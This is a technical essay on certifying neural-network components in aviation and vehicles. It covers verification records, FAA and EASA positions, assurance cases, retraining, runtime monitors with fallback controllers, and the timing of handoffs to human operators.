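7. Independent review: who checked the other records, what they examined, and how the team answered their objections.

For data lineage, Agogino and colleagues want engineers to confirm that they can trace the training, validation and test sets back to the original, undivided dataset. A later record can look perfect even if the data were divided badly.

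Coverage records have to include the judgements that narrowed the analysis. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* proposes dividing each parameter into intervals, removing combinations that physical or operational constraints rule out, and then focusing on the parameters that matter most for safety. The paper demonstrates this with simulation data on mid-air collision avoidance. The method greatly reduces the number of combinations, but a mistaken constraint would remove a real hazard from the analysis, so reviewers need to see each constraint and the reason for it.

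The same is true of the input region in a proof. Suppose a network takes the aircraft's GPS altitude and the outside air pressure. If engineers combine the full range of each, the region includes sea-level pressure at 40,000 feet, a combination that never occurs. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, points out that a counterexample there is not meaningful for certification. Liu suggests using the convex hull instead, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training data. Leading verifiers can work with it directly.

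This should remove many false alarms, but the excluded inputs can still reach the network. For example, a blocked pressure sensor could report sea-level pressure at 40,000 feet. The engineers therefore need to record the data they used to calculate the hull and what will detect an input outside it.

The record of a counterexample depends on how engineers resolved it. If they corrected the property, the correction needs approval from somebody who understands the hazard. If they excluded the input, they changed the operating conditions, so they must also record how the system will detect that input in service. Cofer describes a Boeing collision-avoidance network that failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Changing the property would be hard to justify in that case, because the system exists to handle such encounters.

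Some methods routinely produce failed proofs. In the Collins method for bounding a network's error, which Clavière presents, engineers divide the input space into regions and use a solver to try to prove that the error stays below a threshold in each one. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate new data and divide the region further. A record of how often they had to do this would show reviewers where the network was hardest to verify.

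Timeouts are easily lost if a script collects only finished results. Every query listed in the summary will then appear to have succeeded. Reviewers can catch this by checking that the numbers of proved, refuted and undecided queries add up to the number submitted.

### Does a good process make a good network?

EASA bases its approach on learning assurance, which means planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The draft ED-324 standard similarly recommends activities for data, training, verification and implementation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises these activities over evaluating the deployed component.

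In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on these characteristics, then provide specific evidence that the deployed system meets them. The last column of the table lists suggested evidence for a collision-avoidance network.

| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | Evidence that would fit |
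|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | Share of table entries the network reproduces |
| Behaviour | The output for inputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Proved properties inside; tests of the input checks outside |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Independent tests, or a proved limit on the error |
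| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Confidence intervals from independent tests |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Stability proofs |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid input values | Coverage counts and data records |

A proof fits under the headings for behaviour and sensitivity, and sometimes under expected error. But the definition of unintended behaviour is oddly narrow. If a network advises a turn towards an intruder inside the ODD, that would count as "intended" behaviour with an error, so an applicant shouldn't rely on the unintended behaviour heading alone to cover dangerous mistakes.

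The best reason to insist on process evidence is that product evidence depends on it. A claim based on 300,000 correct answers in a row assumes that the tests were independent and represented real operations, which depends on how engineers collected the data. Suppose a team films landings at 30 frames per second and divides the frames at random between the training and test sets. Nearly every test image then has an almost identical neighbour in the training set. The network could score 99% largely by memorising and still fail at an airport that isn't in the training data. Reviewers can find this problem by checking the data lineage, but not by running the network on the same test set again.

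The FAA's concern is just as practical, since a team can follow every step and still produce a bad network. A solver found the missing turn by analyzing the finished Boeing network, and a review of the training records would probably never have found it. Engineers also have decades of experience with software developed under DO-178C and its earlier editions, so they have some reason to trust the standard's activities. Nobody has comparable experience with learning assurance, so it is hard to know which of its activities improve safety and which only add cost.

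Neither kind of evidence reveals a hazard that nobody thought of. If the engineers forget about aircraft with dead transmitters, the data and the properties will leave them out too, even if every record is in order.

In practice, the two authorities' positions are closer than they appear in this dispute. EASA also focuses on the finished model and prefers not to rely on the training environment, while the FAA's data completeness requirement applies to the development data. The FAA's emphasis seems somewhat more promising for an applicant with a proof, because a proof is direct evidence about the finished component. But the applicant would still need process records to defend the property it chose to prove.

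Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, show how an argument based mainly on the product could look. Most of them work at GE Aerospace, and the FAA funded the work but has not adopted it as policy. Their hypothetical system uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The safety argument has to establish three "overarching properties":

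- Intent: the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what the people responsible for the system want.
- Correctness: the component satisfies the resulting requirements.
- Innocuity: anything in the component that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

The approach doesn't prescribe a tool or procedure for supporting these claims, so an applicant could use a proof. Innocuity is the hardest claim to support, because engineers can't trace the parts of a neural network to the requirements they serve. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to identify every way the component could contribute to an accident, and to prevent or contain each one through requirements on the component or on the systems that use its output. They acknowledge that proving such a list complete is hard.

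Process requirements apply here too. Paul and colleagues require separate data for developing the network and for qualifying it, so that neither team can tailor its work to the other's data. One of their low-level requirements is that the training data include all known variations that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. The design also relies on comparing three camera subsystems to detect wrong answers. If all three networks learned from the same data, they could agree on the same wrong answer, and a reviewer could identify this risk only from the data lineage.

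### The cruise-level adviser

The agreement between the FAA and Collins on Recommended Cruise Level is the best-documented test of what an authority will accept. This function uses a DAL D network to suggest cruising altitudes, and the pilot decides whether to follow them.

Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the aim was to test the certification path rather than offer a new capability. The effort took more than a year of direct work with the FAA. Ford also said that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. This approach is close to the FAA's position.

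Collins submitted its evidence in a white paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the account of training described how Collins collected and curated the data and which tools and parameters it chose. The test results covered accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

The resulting Issue Paper, project number SP06883WI-Q, applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. The FAA didn't relax its demands even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

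This was progress. The 2022 talk *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II* described machine learning as having no recognised means of compliance, even at low criticality. However, an Issue Paper only records how an applicant may show compliance and does not approve a particular piece of equipment.

The white paper also mixes the two kinds of evidence. The FAA objects to too much emphasis on process, but the first submission it accepted describes the training data and procedure as well as the test results. Applicants should probably expect to supply both kinds of evidence to either authority.

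There is no sign that formal analysis received any credit. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe only test results as verification evidence. Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, has worked on formal methods at Collins for years and would have had good reason to mention a proof that the FAA had accepted. The Issue Paper doesn't seem to be public, so a proof may still have played a minor part.

Collins has proved error bounds for another network, or possibly the same one. Clavière's talk, recorded in November 2025, covers an avionics function with a few well-defined inputs. In its summary of the talk, Collins doesn't name the function or claim certification credit for the proof. The precedent shows that an authority can accept a neural network, but it is little help to an applicant with a formal proof.

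### An assurance case for the collision-avoidance network

An assurance case shows how the records and proofs fit together by linking a safety claim to its evidence and stating its assumptions.

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, helps engineers build the machine learning part of the safety case. Its six stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and record why it supports the claim. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee drafting ED-324 drew on AMLAS.

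One published example of such an argument covers the ACAS Xu hybrid controller, the early Safety Net that combined a neural network with a backup table for collision avoidance. Christensen and colleagues explain that the argument uses Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams the links between claims and evidence. It treats the original collision-avoidance table as the formal specification, so if the controller always agrees with the table, engineers have verified it exhaustively against its requirements.

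A short case for a controller of this kind could start from the claim that, within its ODD, the installed controller gives only advisories that the approved table allows. The table below lists four supporting claims.

| Claim | Proof or test | Process record | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved table gives safe advice | Simulated encounters and expert review | Table version, approvals and simulation settings | Pilots and intruders behave as the simulation predicts |
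| The boxes that divide the input space cover the whole ODD | A calculation that finds any gaps | Approved ranges and the reason for each exclusion | Sensor errors stay within stated limits |
| In each box, the network agrees with the table or the table takes over | A proof for each box, or an entry in the backup table | Solver version, table version, counterexamples and timeouts | The solver is sound |
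| The installed software gives the same advisories as the verified controller | Error bounds and tests on the target | Hashes, compiler settings and largest difference found | The aircraft's processor works as specified |

AMLAS normally requires a detailed argument that the training data represents real operations. Here the data is the table, so the main concern is whether the engineers trained and checked the network with the right version of it. For a camera system, the argument about the data would be much longer and probably weaker.

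Suppose simulations show that the table sometimes alerts too late, and its designers correct 600 entries after the engineers have finished their proofs. The proofs remain valid, and tests based on the old table still pass. But the safety argument is now incomplete, because it claims that the new table is safe but relies on proofs about the old one. The aircraft could still give some of the late alerts that the designers had corrected.

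Unless someone recorded the table version used in the proofs, a reviewer may never notice the problem. With that record, engineers can fix it fairly easily. They can find the boxes that depend on the 600 entries, repeat the proofs for only those boxes, and use the table wherever a proof fails.

The case also makes disagreement easier. An expert who doubts the assumption about pilots can challenge it without understanding the solver, and can see that no further proof about the network would answer the objection.

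### What survives retraining

AVSI, an aerospace research consortium, ran a project on when a network needs retraining and how much, for instance after a change to its sensors. Aviation hasn't yet settled this question. At the panel that Evans reports, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation saw periodic updates that don't require full recertification as a useful middle ground between frozen networks and networks that keep learning. He said that regulators and industry still had to define the mechanism.

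An applicant who retrains the network can usually keep the hazard analysis, the requirements and the ODD if the aircraft's function and operating conditions stay the same. The old data records and tool qualification usually remain valid too. The applicant can also keep the properties, but engineers must check that the new network scales its inputs and outputs in the same way.

Evidence about the old weights doesn't automatically apply to the new ones. Engineers have to repeat the performance tests, recalculate the rounding bounds and compare the converted network with the new original. They should also rerun every old counterexample, because a wrong answer immediately shows that an old fault has returned. Passing all of them doesn't prove that the new network is safe.

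Reusing test data can make a passing result less reliable. Suppose a team retrains a network 20 times, none of the versions is good enough, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If these chances are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one version passes. An authority that sees only the successful result will be misled. The engineers should record every attempt and use fresh test data for the version they want to install.

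A proof can sometimes be reused after a network is retrained. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, the output never exceeds 1, and the property allows values up to 1.5. The first layer has six weights and biases. If retraining changes each of them by at most 0.05, each neuron's output changes by at most 0.15, because the inputs are never larger than 1. The network's output therefore changes by at most 0.3 and can't exceed 1.3, so the old proof is still enough to establish the property.

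If the numbers move by up to 0.1, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.6, which isn't good enough. Engineers can then use incremental verification, in which the solver starts from the case splits in the old proof. It recalculates the bounds in each case and splits further only where they are now too loose. This avoids much of the search for useful splits but still produces a complete new proof about the new network.

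Reusing the old splits works best when the network has changed only slightly. If a team retrains a network from different random weights, its neurons may compute entirely different things, and the old splits will be of little use. An applicant that expects to update its network therefore has a reason to retrain from the existing weights and to prove properties with a generous margin.

The authority also needs to know how much checking a change requires. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that providers set a rule in advance for which changes trigger a new evaluation. They want the assurance case updated whenever developers retrain the model, change the data pipeline or use the system in different conditions. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study based on standards and interviews with experts, also proposes making oversight of retraining part of certification. It finds that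 practical guidance for systems already in service is vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

Medical devices offer a more developed model. Since a change in US law in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a **predetermined change control plan** along with a device. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks the manufacturer for three things:

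- a description of the specific changes it expects to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests with acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and expects to add images from new scanners. Its plan could allow retraining on those images, provided that the new version detects at least as many fractures on a protected test set and does no worse for any listed group of patients. The company can release a version that meets these criteria without asking the FDA again. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as detecting tumours, would normally need a new submission.

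Formal verification would fit well into such a plan. The protocol could list the properties that every new version must satisfy, name the solver and checker, and treat a timeout as a failure. An authority that approves a change in advance needs criteria like these, which can be applied with little dispute. However, the FDA doesn't require this kind of proof, and aviation seems to have no equivalent plan for neural networks.

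Under this approach, many small updates could each pass while the conditions in which people use the device drift away from those in the original submission. The plan must therefore limit the total change as well as each update, and the company must keep comparing data from the device in use with the data it used for testing.

### When AI does some of the engineering

AI systems now write code, designs and specifications, so a project may also have to record which parts of its evidence came from AI. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives a method for deciding how AI may take part in each piece of work and what has to happen before engineers use the result. It allows six arrangements:

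- AI produces something, and engineers accept it only if it passes fixed, repeatable checks.
- AI produces something, and a statistical test based on earlier cases decides whether to accept it.
- AI gives advice, and an authorised person does the work.
- AI does the work, and an authorised person decides whether to accept it.
- Engineers keep using an established tool.
- AI takes no part, and the record explains why.

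For each piece of work, the record also includes the requirement, the precise version of it that engineers will check, the evidence they need, and what they will do if the AI's work isn't accepted. Tan treats the approval of a formal specification as a decision that somebody must record. Neither the approval nor a sound checker can prove that the specification captures the original requirement.

Human sign-off also has limits. Tan cites research showing that both experts and beginners rely too heavily on automated advice, and that training alone doesn't prevent this. A second AI system reviewing the first may make the same errors. Tan also cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, which found that their errors were substantially correlated, even between models from different companies. A project that used one AI system to draft a property and another to approve it should therefore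 be careful about calling the review independent.

Tan tried the method on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft's wing spar, the main beam that runs along the wing. The analysis had 17 pieces of work, and the tools and acceptance criteria were fixed before it began. An AI system wrote a program that generated the spar's geometry, and the program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. Established tools did the deterministic calculations, and people had to approve any documents that AI drafted.

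The stress analysis was inconclusive. Engineers calculate stresses by dividing a part into a mesh of small pieces, and the results should settle as the mesh gets finer. The calculated stresses were within the acceptable range, but there wasn't enough evidence that they had settled. Under the rules set in advance, the analysis could not pass, so the decision went to engineering judgement.

This is like a solver timeout on a network that has passed all its tests, because the figures look good but the evidence needed for the claim is missing. Setting the criteria beforehand made it harder to accept the result just because the stresses were low.

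The trial was small, and Tan ran it himself. One successful program is weak evidence of how often an AI system would produce a bad one, or whether the 23 checks would catch it. Tan doesn't claim that the trial shows the spar is safe, that the workflow as a whole is dependable, or that using AI saved time. An engineer who takes over the stress decision would probably still want a finer mesh.

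## Handing control to a human operator when the proof no longer applies

In service, a sensor may fail or an aircraft may fly faster than the proof covers, and the proof then no longer applies. The usual plan is for the automated system to hand control to a human operator. That operator may be busy with something else, so the applicant has to show that the alert will come early enough and that the system stays safe if nobody responds.

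### Watching the proof's assumptions

A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether stated conditions still hold. Engineers can identify which assumptions in the assurance case a monitor could check.

| Assumption | Possible check | Problem that can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs lie in the region the proof covers | Compare each input with its limits | A faulty sensor reports a wrong value within the limits |
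| Sensors are accurate | Compare two independent sensors | One cause, such as ice, affects both |
| Camera images resemble the training images | Calculate how unusual each image looks | An ordinary-looking image that the network gets wrong |
| The installed software runs as verified | Test the memory and time each answer | A fault that has been there since installation |
| Every nearby aircraft broadcasts its position | Look for other aircraft with radar or a camera | An aircraft that the second sensor also fails to detect |

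Range checks are exact and take little computation, but an alert at the limit comes too late. Suppose a proof covers speeds up to 600 knots and the aircraft is gaining 2 knots every second. To give the pilot 15 seconds' warning, the monitor has to alert at 570 knots. Some assumptions fail without warning, as when a sensor stops working between one reading and the next, so no monitor can predict every handoff.

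Checks on images are much less exact. In 2018, Liang, Li and Srikant published ODIN, a method for recognising images unlike those a network was trained on. They set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of familiar images and raised false alarms on the other 5%. In one test, ODIN missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar images, while a simple check of the network's confidence missed 34.7%. Those images came from a different collection of photographs, so they were probably easier to detect than a familiar runway in light fog would be.

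A false-alarm rate of 5% is far too high for continuous use. A camera that takes 30 images a second would set off about 90 false alarms a minute. Engineers can require several unusual images in a row before the alert sounds, but consecutive images look alike, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. Waiting also leaves the operator less time to take over.

Even one false alarm every ten hours could lead operators to ignore alerts. If a real problem occurs once in 1,000 hours, about 99% of alerts will be false. An applicant should therefore report false alarms per hour of operation as well as the share of real problems the monitor misses.

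### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, and a simpler backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the backup, without needing a human response, before the advanced controller can bring the system into a state the backup couldn't handle.

Consider a car that a network drives towards a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the deceleration under full braking. The backup controller simply brakes. It can stop in time if

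B = d − v²/(2b)

is zero or more. At 30 metres per second, with b = 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop. While the car brakes, the distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. If B is at least zero when braking begins, the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

The monitor must switch slightly before B reaches 0. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 3 metres between checks. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 9 metres. The monitor should therefore switch when B falls to about 12 metres, or a little more if the network might be accelerating the car.

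This arrangement is attractive for certification because the proof about stopping doesn't depend on the network. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are conventional programs with written requirements. They still need to show that the network drives well enough to avoid constant switching.

ASTM F3269 is aviation's main standard for this approach, known as run-time assurance. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for drones and broadened it to aircraft generally in 2021. The standard describes how to place a monitor around a "complex function", such as a neural network, and switch to a recovery function when necessary. A drone's recovery functions might include landing and returning to its starting point.

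The monitor also depends on assumptions. On a wet road, b might be 3, and the car would need 150 metres to stop instead of 75. A monitor that still used the dry-road figure would switch much too late. Engineers could always assume a wet road, but the car would then brake unnecessarily on dry roads.

If the distance d comes from the same camera network that missed a pedestrian, the monitor will also treat the road as clear. Simplex therefore works better for networks that control a vehicle than for those that detect objects, unless an independent sensor supplies d.

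### Proving a little of the future at a time

The quantity B in the braking example is a **barrier function**. It is zero or more in every permitted starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it cannot fall below zero while the controller is working. A function with these properties proves that the system stays safe. For complicated systems, engineers can train a second neural network as the barrier function. This "neural certificate" does not prove safety until somebody verifies it, and checking the whole state space may take too long.

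Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check a neural certificate during operation rather than beforehand, and only for the states the system could reach soon. This can require far fewer points. If a system has six variables and a check needs 100 grid points for each, covering the whole space takes a trillion points, while following one path through it might take only 100.

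At each step, their monitor:

1. calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within the chosen time
2. lets the system continue if the region contains no unsafe state
3. otherwise finds a place on the certificate's boundary, where B = 0, between the current state and an unsafe one
4. checks the certificate there and in neighbouring areas, where each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive and the conditions become simple linear ones
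5. triggers a fail-safe response if any of those checks fail

The monitor needs limits on what the controller can command and a model of how the system moves, but it doesn't need access to the controller itself. It also has to allow for the time its own calculations take. To guarantee h seconds of warning with checks every ε seconds, the monitor looks 2ε + h seconds ahead. For 20 seconds of warning and checks every 0.1 seconds, that is 20.2 seconds.

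Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite. A conventional verifier proved two small certificates in 50 and 253 seconds, timed out after two hours on a third with eight layers of 16 neurons, and quickly found that a fourth, with 16 layers, was wrong. The researchers then ran the monitor from 323 random starting states. It raised no warnings for the two proved certificates. For the faulty one, it flagged 5 runs with a 4-second lookahead and 181 (56%) with a 20-second lookahead.

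A warning meant that the certificate failed somewhere the satellite could go, though it might never have gone there. Looking further ahead gives an operator more time but can cause more unnecessary handoffs. The experiment doesn't show how many flagged runs would have become dangerous, so it gives no false-alarm rate or miss rate for accidents.

The average check took less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the certificate's boundary. The system may also be too close to danger by then for the fail-safe response to work. An applicant would need a limit on how long any check can take on the actual hardware.

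### What the rules require of the human

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, set out, the version adopted in 2024 requires that overseers be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something is wrong
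- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. It must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

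Neither article specifies how much time an overseer should have. The requirement for a stop button also fits some products better than others. A factory robot can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its designers have to decide what "a safe state" means.

Aviation rules will have to take these requirements into account, although the articles don't apply directly to aircraft. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. This question is useful for a handoff because the operator takes over when conditions are abnormal.

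Rules for cars are more specific. A UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The resulting regulation is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation will become law unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months.

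The draft's supporting guidance distinguishes features that rely on a "fallback user" from those that don't. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to clarify that guidance, requires both kinds to try to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain (ODD). Under this reading, a manufacturer couldn't omit the automatic fallback just because a human was available.

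An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, does contain a time limit. In the version adopted in 2020, the system keeps driving after it issues a takeover request, which the rule calls a "transition demand", and must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually slowing to a stop in its lane. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, except in cases such as a severe failure.

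British law is more general. The relevant part of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), requires the government to set authorisation requirements with five aims, as far as reasonably practicable. Users, including those with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand to take control. The transition period must be long enough for them to prepare and take over, and the vehicle must drive safely and legally throughout it. At the end of the period, the vehicle must give a further alert and deal safely with a user who still hasn't taken control. The Act leaves the length of the transition period to later decisions.

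### The handoff as a timed state machine

Engineers can model such rules with four states and a clock. The clock starts at zero when the alert begins, and D is the operator's deadline.

| State | Who has control | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The network | The monitor predicts a problem, and the system moves to alert; if there is no time for a handoff, it moves to fallback |
| Alert | The network, or the verified backup if the network is already unreliable | The operator confirms the takeover before D, or the system moves to fallback at D |
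| Human control | The operator | The system returns to normal if the operator requests it and the proof's assumptions hold again |
| Automatic fallback | The verified backup | The vehicle reaches a safe state, or the operator deliberately takes over |

The choice of what happens at D matters a great deal. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a human who acts as a "gate", whose approval the system needs before it can proceed, and one who acts as a "switch", who can stop a system that otherwise carries on. A computer that gives a person a few seconds to veto its action has a switch.

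A gate that waits for a person's response works for a loan application, which can be delayed. In a moving vehicle, the system must switch to its fallback if the person doesn't respond. Baum and Laux also point out that emergency braking happens too fast for a person to correct, so people can only influence it beforehand, for example by setting its sensitivity.

Engineers should try to prove at least these properties of the model:

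- In every state the system can reach, exactly one controller is in charge.
- Every alert leads to human control or automatic fallback within D seconds.
- The system never enters human control without a deliberate confirmation from the operator.
- Whenever the fallback begins, it has enough time left to finish its manoeuvre.
- The system never returns to normal while one of the proof's assumptions is known to be false.

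The second property can be written as:

whenever the system enters alert, it enters human control or fallback at some time t ≤ D

The proof is short. The alert state has only two exits, and the clock forces the system through one of them at D. A model checker, which examines every possible sequence of events in a model, can carry out this kind of proof for a much larger design. UPPAAL is a well-known model checker for systems with clocks.

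The first property is easier to get wrong. If the network gives up control as soon as the operator touches the stick, but the stick becomes active 0.2 seconds later, nobody controls the aircraft in between. Engineers can keep the network in control until the stick is active, but then both may send commands for a moment, so the design needs a rule for which command the aircraft follows. Another conflict arises if the operator confirms exactly at D, because both exits are then open.

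The real program also has to match the model. If the program reads its clock every 0.1 seconds, it may react 0.1 seconds late. If the true limit is 8 seconds, engineers should set D to 7.9 or less.

Researchers have applied formal methods to human–automation interaction for more than two decades. In a 2002 paper, Degani and Heymann modelled both the machine and what the user believes about it. They then ran the two models together and looked for cases in which the user would expect one mode while the machine was in another. Their examples included an autopilot.

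In work published in 2002, John Rushby used a model checker to analyse an incident that researchers had observed in an MD-88 flight simulator. The autopilot was preparing to level off at the selected altitude when a pilot changed the rate of climb. This cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft kept climbing. The model checker found the sequence automatically by comparing the autopilot with a simple model of what a pilot would expect.

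These methods could find a handoff in which the operator believes the fallback is active when it has already ended. But the results depend on the model of the operator. A model checker can show that a confused operator could cause an accident, but it can't determine how often operators get confused or how quickly they respond.

### An illustrative example: 12 seconds to the hazard

As an illustration, suppose a vehicle will reach a hazard in 12 seconds. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the problem, presenting the alert takes another 0.5, and the manoeuvre to avoid the hazard takes 3. That leaves 8 seconds for the operator.

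Assume that response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 seconds and a sigma of 0.5. This means that half the operators respond within 4 seconds, most take between 2 and 8, and a few take much longer. If T is the response time and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the share of late responses is:

P(T > 8) = 1 − Φ(ln(8/4)/0.5) ≈ 8.3%

About one handoff in twelve is late, even though the typical operator has twice the time they need. The average response time is therefore a poor basis for choosing D. The table gives the warning time needed to reduce the share of late responses.

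| Late responses | Time for the operator | Warning before the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 8.0 s | 12.0 s |
| 1% | 12.8 s | 16.8 s |
| 0.1% | 18.8 s | 22.8 s |
| One in a million | 43.1 s | 47.1 s |

Warning the operator earlier can mean more alerts. In the satellite experiment, the monitor with the faulty certificate flagged 38% of runs when it looked 16 seconds ahead, compared with 2% at 4 seconds. The figures would differ for another system, but its designer would still have to check whether a longer warning causes more unnecessary alerts.

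The figures are also sensitive to the spread. If sigma is 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 16.8-second warning leaves 4.8% of handoffs late rather than 1%. An applicant who measured the median accurately but guessed the spread could therefore misestimate the share of late handoffs by a factor of almost five.

The fallback has to fit into the same 12 seconds. If it needs 5 seconds for its manoeuvre instead of 3, D must fall from 8 seconds to 6, and the system will then reach fallback in about 21% of handoffs. A longer warning would give the operator more time, but one may not be possible when a sensor fails suddenly. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the automatic fallback.

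### How quickly, and how well, people take over

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured takeover times with 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers travelled on a motorway at 70 miles per hour and received requests to resume control in situations that weren't urgent. Their median time was about 4.6 seconds when they were only monitoring the car and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from roughly 2 to 26 seconds.

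With a median of 4.6 seconds and the illustrative sigma of 0.5, a response should take 26 seconds or longer in about one in 3,700 handoffs. The study recorded a 26-second response despite its small size, which suggests that the real distribution has a longer tail. But the drivers had no reason to hurry, so the result may exaggerate how slow people would be in an emergency.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover times in a meta-analysis and found that people responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when they weren't using a handheld device. The effect of experience makes it harder for applicants to rely on these experiments, because a participant who has done ten takeovers in an hour is a poor stand-in for a driver who hasn't had to take over in six months.

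A driver who responds quickly may not be ready to take over. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. If an applicant counts a hand on the wheel as a successful takeover, D may be much too short. The definition of a response should include everything the operator needs to do to avoid the hazard, and the measurements should use the same definition.

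Operators who respond on time can still make the wrong decision because they trust the system too much. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians each examined MRI scans for torn knee ligaments with and without AI assistance. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with assistance to automation bias. Because this is a share of the errors, it doesn't show that assistance made the clinicians less accurate overall.

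In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of those ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Experience clearly helped, but even the experts followed many bad suggestions. Wrong suggestions were far more common in the study than they would be in a good product, and the radiologists knew they were in an experiment. Still, the result is a serious problem for any design that relies on an operator to notice errors without an alert. A handoff has an advantage because the monitor alerts the operator. If the monitor fails to detect the problem, however, the operator has to notice it unaided, as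 the radiologists did.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish three forms of effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Finding the system's errors is harder, and combining human and machine judgement so that the pair performs better than either alone is the hardest. An applicant should say which of these it expects from the operator, because evidence that the operator can take over doesn't show that the operator can find errors.

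### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues contrast two ways an auditor could check human oversight, a checklist and an empirical test. The checklist would cover, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In the empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors and intervened correctly.

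Checklists are inexpensive to use, and different auditors are likely to reach the same answers. They also catch basic mistakes, such as an override that doesn't work in one mode. But the illustrative system, with 8.3% late responses, could pass every item on the list, and so could a system with 30%.

Current proposals lean towards checklists. Buscemi and colleagues list methods for verifying human oversight under the AI Act, including manual override and supervisory control. They classify every one of these methods, as well as handing control to a human after a failure, as a "control" rather than a "test". An auditor following their list would confirm that a mechanism exists but wouldn't have to measure how well people use it.

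Testing handoffs experimentally takes many trials. By the 3/n rule, an applicant needs about 300 handoffs without a late response to support a claim that at most 1% are late. A design with a true late rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of passing, so even a good design will usually fail. The applicant can run more trials and allow a few late responses, if it sets both numbers in advance.

Those trials should also be independent. Thirty operators who each perform ten handoffs provide less evidence than 300 operators who perform one each, especially if only the first handoff surprises them. Langer and colleagues add that results may not carry over to another setting, and that nobody has settled whether to repeat the tests after each software update or change of staff.

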